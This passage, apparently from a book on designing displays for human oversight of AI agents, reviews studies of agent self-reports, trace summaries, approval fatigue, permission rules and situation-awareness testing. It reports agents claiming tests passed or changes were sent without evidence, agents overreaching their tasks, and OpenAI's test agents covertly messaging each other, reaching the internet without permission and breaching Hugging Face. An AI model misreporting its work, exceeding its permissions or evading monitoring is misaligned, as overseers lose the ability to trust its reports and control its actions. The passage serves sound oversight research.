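Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often self-reports were wrong. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not settle. To check the model, a person judged 99 of these claims without seeing its verdicts. The model marked 67% of them as supported, and the person marked 36%. Their agreement was 0.185 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, and the study provides no reliable estimate of how often agents make false claims.

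The person's verdicts don't provide one either, since the 99 claims were not a random sample of everything the agents reported. But individual cases show what can go wrong. In one self-report, an agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only run text searches through the test files. In another, an agent wrote that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no command to send anything. Neither case proves that an agent intended to deceive, and the tests in the first case might have passed if anyone had run them.

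About a third of all the claims were about outcomes like these. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that a display should link each outcome claim to the action that verified it, and mark claims that have no such action. For "all tests pass", the display could show the test command, the result and whether the agent changed any files afterwards. A supervisor could then quickly see that a result was out of date.

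The researchers also compared the self-reports with the agents' plans. Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average, but developers corrected the work no more often when it departed further from the plan, so abandoning steps was not in itself a bad sign. When an agent had followed its plan exactly, its report usually matched the log at least as well as it matched the plan. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. The measure is coarse, because it compares only types of action and their order, and most reports make few claims. But it suggests that a self-report may be least informative about the work when the agent has departed from its plan, so a display should show the planned steps beside the ones the agent carried out.

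### What a good summary leaves out

A good self-report should leave out most of the agent's actions, such as routine file openings, because a full list would bury the few that matter. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 of the 355,942 actions (0.3%) looked like commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. The omission measure gives a missing deletion the same weight as a missing file search.

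Consider two invented self-reports on the same session:

- "Read the payment code. Found the fault. Fixed the rounding. All tests pass."
- "Changed how payments are rounded. Ran 40 tests afterwards; two failed, as they had before. Deleted the old price table. Found no rule for refunds, so assumed they round the same way."

Both reports make four claims and omit nearly everything in the log. The developer would learn only from the second to check for a backup of the price table and ask someone about refunds. The second report's last claim is probably the most useful, but it is about an assumption, and the log may have no entry for that. If it has none, including the claim would not improve a report's score on the omission measure.

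A designer can work out what to include in a summary, as in any other display, from the judgement it has to support. A developer deciding whether to accept a repair needs to know what changed, what evidence there is that it works, what can't be undone, and what the agent assumed or failed to find. A summary that covers all this is still the agent's own account, so each claim should link to something the developer can check.

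### Four visits to an aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people find mistakes made by Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent's trace shows its plan, a written description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about AI agents.

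In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, because people often do something else while an agent works. They could change the agent's plan and try again, but one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza still went wrong. So did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year.

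A trace is not always a reliable check on an agent. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded that the agent had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

The agent's most common mistake in the aquarium task was estimating the price of a child's ticket after failing to find it, which happened in six attempts. This was an ordinary factual error, since the aquarium has a price for children. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

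Other parts of the question had no single right answer. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest, and one only weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

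With invented prices, it is easy to see how much these choices matter. Suppose passes for the family cost $300, the two-year-old goes free, and the other tickets cost the following:

| Assumption | Adult | Child | Four visits | Saving with passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, visitors from outside the state | $35 | $25 | $380 | $80 |
| Weekends, visitors from outside the state | $45 | $30 | $480 | $180 |
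| Weekdays, state residents | $30 | $20 | $320 | $20 |

An agent could report any of these savings without an arithmetic error. Only the family knows where it lives and which days it prefers. The display can help by showing which assumptions change the answer. The passes save money in every row, so if the family only wants to know whether to buy them, it needs no more information. If it will buy them only to save at least $50, the agent needs to ask where the family lives.

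The agent's own assumptions were also inconsistent. It assumed that the family lived outside the state for the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, but that they lived in the state for a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observe that in cases like these, the benchmark's official answer was the one that took the fewest steps to find.

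Some participants changed their standards after seeing what the agent had done, as the developers using EvalGen did. Several added items to their order after seeing the menu. One participant got only five of the six relevant tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". The four gaps between an accurate reading and an acceptable result therefore remain even when every fact in a self-report is right. But the ten failures at the aquarium were more than matters of taste, because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

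### Three summaries of the same kind of trace

Participants in the first study found the trace long, repetitive and hard to return to, so the researchers designed three summaries and tested them in a second study. Eight of its 12 participants had also taken part in the first. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation design gave a written explanation with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and, separately, the assumptions the agent had made. Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm.

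| Summary | Wrong answers judged properly | Right answers judged properly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart made this mistake easy because a sensible sequence of steps looks the same whether or not the agent misread a page. The specification drew attention to the answer instead, but some participants struggled to connect the specification with what the agent had done and went back to the full trace more often.

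The percentages for wrong answers are 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each summary had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to spot. The study is a reason to test a list of requirements and assumptions properly, but it doesn't establish how well one works.

### The final interface

The third study was a fairer comparison. It had 12 new participants, and the agent produced its answers with OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of the older GPT-4o used in the second study. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface, and half the answers were wrong. The new interface linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a red cross that it had not, and a yellow question mark that this was unknown.

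Participants were right 73% of the time with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface. Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples, was 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94). The interface might therefore have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate.

The new interface probably helped less than the percentages suggest. They correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

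Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new interface. The effect is large (g = 0.85), but the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and participants made only 11 such judgements with each display. When they accepted a right answer, their confidence was 5.0 with the ordinary trace and 4.7 with the new interface.

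Together, these averages are more worrying than the rise alone. With the ordinary trace, people felt noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, but with the new interface they felt about equally sure of both. Someone who decides what to recheck based on how sure they feel would lose a useful clue.

The green ticks may be partly to blame, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. Participants who compared the tick with the trace were therefore comparing two versions of one statement, as in the cross-checks on the *Royal Majesty*. A tick would be stronger evidence if it were based on the web page itself or on a separate search.

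The interface seemed to help people find errors sooner. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace, though the interval for this difference also includes zero. Participants could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Few people would check every task they delegate that thoroughly, and newer agents may make errors that are rarer and harder to spot.

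### Finding an entry and judging the work

A well-designed trace can make it easier to look up what an agent did. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that separates an agent's reasoning, commands, files and use of time into different views. Eight people used it to answer questions about one long agent run, and used an existing display for another run. They took 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 with the old one, and got 93% right instead of 80%, although one very low score pulled down the old display's average.

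The questions were about facts such as how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and which commands it had run. In Endsley's terms, they mainly tested whether people could perceive such facts. Someone can find in seconds that an agent spent 40 minutes training a model without knowing whether it trained the right one. AgentGUI's results are therefore compatible with the disappointing accuracy in the Microsoft study, where people had to judge whether the answer was right.

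Some traces also include the model's written reasoning, which a supervisor could mistake for a direct view of why it acted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research that found stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced an answer. In their own data, only 11.5% of sessions contained any separate reasoning text, which was typically 40 characters long and probably a summary.

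### Approving one action at a time

Besides reviewing traces and self-reports afterward, a supervisor can control an agent by approving its actions in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that by default asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

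Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they dealt with such requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

An experiment by Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, suggests that people miss most dangerous commands when they are asked to approve an AI agent's actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, during which one approval request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

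Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automated check. The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, though the people who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. As with any alarm, the value of the check also depends on how often it blocks something harmless.

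Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them, according to Anthropic. The high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. Users may also have more reason to object to a plan. But a plan describes more directly what they care about, which is what the agent intends to do to their project, whereas they may have to work out what a command would do.

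*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file, and the request doesn't show the code. Of the 290 reports the paper analyses, 31 involved uninformative requests like this one. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

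People can set rules in advance to reduce the number of requests they receive from an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared this with two alternatives, using a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of them beyond its assigned task. Some participants approved or refused every action. Others decided only the ten that a model passed on to them, which included all seven. The rest wrote four rules in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, the rules blocked the least overreach. Participants had set most of them to "ask", so they still had to make decisions during the day, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

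Even an action within the assigned task may need approval. If someone asks an agent to arrange a ride to the airport, booking one is part of the task, but the person may still want to see the price first. A rule that only checks whether the task requires an action can't account for that preference.

A better request would describe the action's effect in the supervisor's terms, such as "deletes 214 photographs; no backup exists", and show what the action contributes to the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that approval screens should connect a request with earlier actions, because a step that is harmless alone can complete something harmful. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a customer list and to post on a website, but not to post the list. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action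 or a whole approach, because an agent that is refused one command for deleting the photographs might otherwise try another.

Experienced users may be solving part of the problem themselves. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have replaced many small decisions with general monitoring. This could work well if the display shows when to step in, though the limits on attention that Bainbridge described could make it less effective.

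### Alerts that did not stop a test

Companies that run many agents at once rely on automated alerts so that staff know when to step in. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI describes what its staff had learned from earlier warnings.

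In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board, and found that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. The staff who investigated traced the sweep to the hacking test and found that its agents were leaving each other messages and using the software store to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

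After an outage, a second alert on 5 July led to stronger evidence, which showed that someone had gained administrator control of the software store. Staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

Both alerts were accurate, and both times the staff found out what had triggered them. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. The test's purpose may help explain the June decision. Agents told to find and exploit weaknesses might well run a port sweep while staying within the rules, so the sweep alone was weak evidence that they had broken them. The message board was better evidence, because nobody had asked the agents to create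 one. In July, the staff seem to have treated the incident mainly as a fault in the software store, which they could repair, and not as a reason to reconsider whether to keep the agents running.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Judging the June decision fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

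OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure about an alert. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour, and if the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The staff who investigated the port sweep in June looked for a reason to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false. The rule will interrupt some harmless work, and if most of the alerts are false, the people answering them may feel pressure to clear them quickly. The company is also defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who has the authority to stop a test.

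## Testing what the supervisor has learned

A designer who has traced every reading on a display to its source may still not know whether the display improves people's judgment. OpenAI's staff received two accurate alerts, found out what had triggered them, and then let the hacking tests continue. To learn what supervisors conclude from a display, testers must have them use it on cases whose true state the testers already know.

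### Planting faults

The tester starts from the judgements that the designer listed at the outset, for instance with goal-directed task analysis. Before anyone takes the test, the tester has to write down the right answer for each judgement, the time allowed and the action that should follow. Otherwise, the tester may count whatever people happened to notice as understanding.

Suppose a supervisor has to judge whether to accept a coding agent's repairs. The tester takes 20 real repairs, checks them thoroughly and puts a fault into ten of them. One now rounds refunds wrongly, and another passes its tests only because the tester removed the one that failed. The ten sound repairs are just as necessary, because without them a supervisor who rejected everything would get full marks.

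*Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) describes a technique called "testable responses", in which the tester plants an event that should call for a clear, visible action from anyone who has understood it. In one flight-simulator study cited in the paper, pilots about to land overheard radio messages suggesting that another aircraft was still on the runway. Most asked the controller to confirm this instead of immediately breaking off the landing. A tester who accepted only breaking off the landing immediately would have marked these pilots as unaware, so the list of correct responses has to include every sensible reaction.

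People who have seen three faults in an hour start looking for a fourth. Pina and colleagues therefore advise keeping planted unusual events to a realistic rate, which limits how much a tester can learn from each person. They also advise against measuring workload in the same session, because these events change the workload.

A tester comparing two displays needs to show the same cases on both, without showing anyone the same case twice. If the cases differ, one display may do better only because the faults in its cases were easier to spot, a weakness of Microsoft's comparison of three summaries. Recording people's reasons also helps. Most of the pilots who took over from the autopilot in Johnson and Pritchett's simulator did the right thing without knowing what was wrong, so a tester who recorded only their actions would have wrongly concluded that the display had explained the fault.

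The tester should then repeat the test with new faults after some weeks of ordinary use. People may perform worse with an unfamiliar diagram in the first session than they will after practice, which is one reason the long DURESS experiment ran for six months. They may also respond better to an alert at first than after they have dismissed it many times.

### Liking a display and feeling sure

Asking people what they think of a display takes much less effort than testing what they have learned from it. In *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays*, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues adapted a flowchart that test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. Their version leads the user to one of ten ratings, from an excellent display to one that lacks critical information. Sixty students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried it after supervising simulated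 vehicles for 15 minutes. 86% of them thought it had helped them identify deficiencies, and 32% said they could not have identified them without it.

Such ratings are useful early in a design because users notice clutter, slow menus and actions that take too many steps. But people can report missing information only if they know it should be there. Donmez and colleagues illustrate their worst rating with Three Mile Island, but the operators there trusted the valve lamp and had no reason to give that rating until it was too late.

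People's ratings of their own situation awareness have a similar weakness, since they measure what people think they know. Pina and colleagues cite experiments in which about half the participants based their rating on how much information they had attended to, and the other half on how much they thought they had missed. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, reports that most studies found no significant correlation between the most common self-rating scale and tests of what people knew.

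Confidence is still worth recording beside each answer, because a supervisor who is sure of a wrong answer will not recheck it. In the Microsoft study, the new interface seemed to make people surer of the wrong answers they accepted while barely improving their accuracy. It could easily have looked like a success in a satisfaction survey.

### Questions during the task

A more direct way to find out what people know is to ask them factual questions while they work. Endsley devised the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The tester stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens, asks a set of questions and then compares the answers with the simulation's own records. The questions should cover all three levels of situation awareness. These examples are invented:

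| Level | Leaking tank | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | How much water is in the tank? | Which files has the agent changed? |
| Understanding | Is water leaving by some route other than the outlet? | Does the last test result apply to the program as it now stands? |
| Foreseeing | Will the tank overflow in the next ten minutes if nobody acts? | What will happen to refunds if you accept this repair? |

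The blank screen makes SAGAT partly a test of memory. A supervisor who knows where to find the volume has little reason to remember it, and may answer wrongly despite having followed the process well. The stops also interrupt the work, and a real power plant can't be paused for questions. SAGAT is easier to use with a finished agent run, because nothing changes while the reviewer answers.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the display stays in view and the task keeps running while the tester asks one question at a time and measures how long each answer takes. Someone who has the answer in mind replies quickly, someone who knows where to look takes longer, and someone who has to search takes longest. This is arguably the fairer test for a display meant to be looked at. But a busy supervisor also answers slowly, so a long delay may reflect workload rather than ignorance.

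With either method, a question can give away its own answer. Someone who hears "Is water leaving by some other route?" will watch for leaks from then on. The tester can reduce this effect by mixing such questions with others and by planting some faults that no question mentions.

### Does knowing more lead to doing better?

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) covered 243 studies and found SAGAT and SPAM about equally good at predicting performance. The average correlation with performance was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. SAGAT was more sensitive, detecting differences in awareness in 94% of cases, compared with 64% for SPAM.

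These averages are probably too high. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) collected all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers Endsley had used. Endsley had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so, which left out about half. With every result included, the average across methods fell to 0.29. The sensitivity scores have a related problem, because a paper could get the full score with one significant result, however many others it reported. A typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations, which gives it a 79% chance of at least one significant result if the true correlation is 0.29.

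A later meta-analysis by Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) covered 678 results from 77 papers found through a systematic search. The average correlation between situation awareness and performance was 0.26, and individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, describes the association with task performance as moderate.

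A correlation of 0.26 means that a supervisor's understanding only weakly predicts how well they will perform. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the better-informed half of a group has about a 58% chance of being in the better-performing half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. So an increase in correct answers isn't enough reason to accept a display. The questions are more useful for finding out why people failed. If reviewers accept a faulty repair, they may not have seen that a file changed, or they may have seen it without realising that the test result was out of date. These two failures need different changes to the display.

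### Validating a control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses much of this procedure in its reviews of control rooms. Its guide NUREG-0700 (Revision 3, 2020) contains detailed guidelines for displays, alarms and controls. NUREG-0711 (Revision 3, 2012) covers the whole process of designing a control room around the people who will work in it, and separates verification from validation.

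In verification, reviewers check whether the control room has every display and control that the operators' tasks require, and whether each one follows the guidelines. In validation, crews run the complete system on a simulator that closely matches the plant. The operators should resemble the plant's future staff and should not have helped with the design. The scenarios include normal operation, equipment failures, and accidents. The design team sets the criteria for success in advance and measures what happens to the plant, how the crew carries out its tasks, and the crew's situation awareness and workload. The team uses some measures to decide whether the design passes and others to help explain a failure. It then has to deal with the problems it finds.

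The lamp at Three Mile Island shows why both stages matter. It could have passed a check against display guidelines by having the right colour, size and label. A scenario with a jammed valve would have exposed its flaw, but only if someone had thought to include one.

Full crews and simulators are expensive, so there are few tests. If six crews out of six handle an accident correctly, the result is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Such validation can reveal a serious flaw much more easily than it can prove a display safe.

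### Better informed or just more suspicious?

With cases cheap enough to test in large numbers, such as an AI system's written outputs, it is tempting to report the percentage of correct verdicts. Suppose people judge 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones with each of two displays, and flag the ones they think are bad (the numbers are invented):

| | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Correct verdicts | d′ |
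|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 60 | 10 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 1.53 |
| Display B | 80 | 30 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 1.37 |

People with display B caught 20 more bad outputs but also flagged 20 more good ones. The last column gives their discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how well people tell bad outputs from good ones, whatever their general readiness to flag things:

d′ = z(share of bad outputs flagged) − z(share of good outputs flagged)

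Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For display A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, and subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.53. For display B, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(30%) is −0.52, so d′ is 1.37. Someone who flags outputs at random has a d′ of 0, however many they flag.

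The formula assumes that every output leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspect it is. Bad outputs look more suspect on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags everything above a threshold. A more informative display moves the groups apart. A display with more red on it may only lower the threshold, as seems to have happened with display B. If people using display A had flagged 30% of good outputs, as people using B did, they would have caught about 84% of the bad ones, slightly more than people caught with B. This calculation assumes that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of the same width.

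B may still be the better choice if nobody can get people to lower their threshold with A. In this test, B led to 20 fewer misses and 20 more needless flags than A, so it is preferable whenever a miss does more harm than a needless check. It would clearly be preferable for a prescription that a pharmacist can recheck in a minute.

The number of needless flags per extra bad output caught depends on how common bad outputs are. Suppose only 1% are bad, so that 10,000 outputs include 100 bad ones, and people flag the same shares of good and bad outputs as before. With B, they still catch 20 more bad outputs, but they also raise 1,980 more needless flags, or 99 for each extra catch. People would probably soon start flagging fewer outputs, which is another reason to repeat the test under working conditions.

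The test also has to be large. With 100 outputs of each kind per display, chance alone could easily produce a difference in d′ of 0.17. Establishing that A is more informative would take well over 1,000 of each kind. The smaller test would show only that the extra bad outputs people caught with B are no evidence that B informed them better.

### When there is no answer key

Calculating d′ requires knowing which outputs are bad. Suppose a housing office uses an AI system to draft replies to tenants' complaints, and a supervisor approves each draft based on a short summary and a tone score. The replies should be considerate. The office can't be as certain that a planted reply is inconsiderate as it could be that a planted rounding error is wrong, but it can still test the display.

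The office could ask supervisors to judge 100 drafts from the display and, some weeks later, to judge them again after reading the full complaint and reply. If they reject ten after the full reading, the office should check how many of those ten they had also rejected from the display, because overall agreement can mislead, like the valve lamp's overall accuracy. The later judgments aren't a perfect standard, since people may remember their first answers and stick to them. Reading the full letters may also change their idea of what is considerate, as grading tweets changed the developers' criteria in Shankar and colleagues' study. Giving the full letters to different supervisors avoids the memory problem but introduces differences between people.

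Consistency is another clue to what a supervisor has learned. If a supervisor reverses 15 of 50 verdicts when shown the same summaries a month later, but only 5 of 50 when rereading the full letters, the summaries are probably leaving out something that matters. High consistency proves much less, because a large green tick could make everyone approve the same bad letter every time. If two supervisors disagree about whether a letter gives a date for the repair, the display has failed to convey a fact. But if both know that it gives no date and disagree about whether that is acceptable, a clearer display won't resolve the disagreement.

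The office can also ask the tenants, since only they can report whether a letter made them feel that someone had listened. But a tenant whose request the office refused may dislike even a courteous reply, so the office should compare letters that gave the same decision. Some of the tenants who felt most ignored may not answer. Tenants will also disagree, and someone has to decide how much each complaint should count.

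The tests are most informative when their results differ. If supervisors judge letters the same way from the display as from the full text, but tenants find the approved letters dismissive, the display is working and the office's standard needs to change.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors at Saarland University in Germany who oversaw an AI learning assistant for months without an agreed standard. The 159 students on their statistics course could work through exercises with the assistant. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

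By the first workshop, after six weeks, the tutors were describing the task as boring, tiring and repetitive. Most also doubted that their feedback had any effect. In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Tutors valued it highly, because they could concentrate on the more interesting ones |
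| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created what one tutor called "a sense of community" |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted them more often |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but tutors wanted continuous changes |
| Saving conversations for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to get advice on difficult cases |
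| Messages to students | Some tutors found them a more direct way to intervene, but students could not reply |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. In the discussions, the tutors spoke warmly of their new contact with each other, but in the questionnaires all except one rated the task as sociable as before or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new page may have made tutors notice how little contact the work involved.

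The tutors still doubted the effect of their feedback after the new interface was introduced, and they had good reason to. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before exposing students to changes based on it, so the feedback altered the assistant only once, when the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions to ask for shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer. A tutor who wrote a comment in week 4 could not have seen it change anything that week. The display could have reported what had happened to each comment and how often hints gave away the answer before and after the revision, but apart from that revision there was no effect to show.

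The tutors also didn't know what they were supposed to achieve. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display the current standard, show tutors where they disagree and help them discuss it, but that somebody else has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. Until that happens, nobody can calculate how well the tutors detect errors, because nobody has settled what counts as an error.

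The study therefore shows how the tutors experienced the work, but not how many poor answers they caught. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, at the end of term, when their other work was increasing. Because there were only eight participants, the researchers rightly treat the questionnaires as supporting evidence only.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, helps to explain why experience matters for accuracy too. It draws on a framework in which effective oversight requires enough knowledge, the power to change the outcome, control over one's own attention and the motivation to do the job well. In the study's workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one and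 found this frustrating and ineffective. A short test with keen volunteers mainly measures knowledge, and may miss a loss of attention or motivation that appears after two months.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these demands legally binding for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that grade students. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations, foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm, and arrangements for human oversight.

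Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It also lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The tests in this table are suggestions and do not come from the Act.

| What the supervisor must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Plant faults, some of them in unfamiliar cases |
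| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | After weeks of use, plant a wrong output in a long run of right ones |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask what a reading means for the decision at hand |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Include cases where an accurate output is a poor reason to act |
| Intervene or stop the system | Time the stop, and check that the system has really stopped as well as what the display shows |

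These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as grading, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

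Neither article gives a test procedure or a pass mark for a display. The Act leaves technical detail largely to harmonised standards, and a provider that follows one can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Other industries already have documents that call for tests with users, such as NUREG-0711 and IEC 62366-1. The latter, an international standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to evaluate the finished interface in situations where a mistake could cause harm. A provider of a high-risk AI system could adapt this approach, but the provider of an essay-marking system would first have to get teachers to agree on which marks are wrong.
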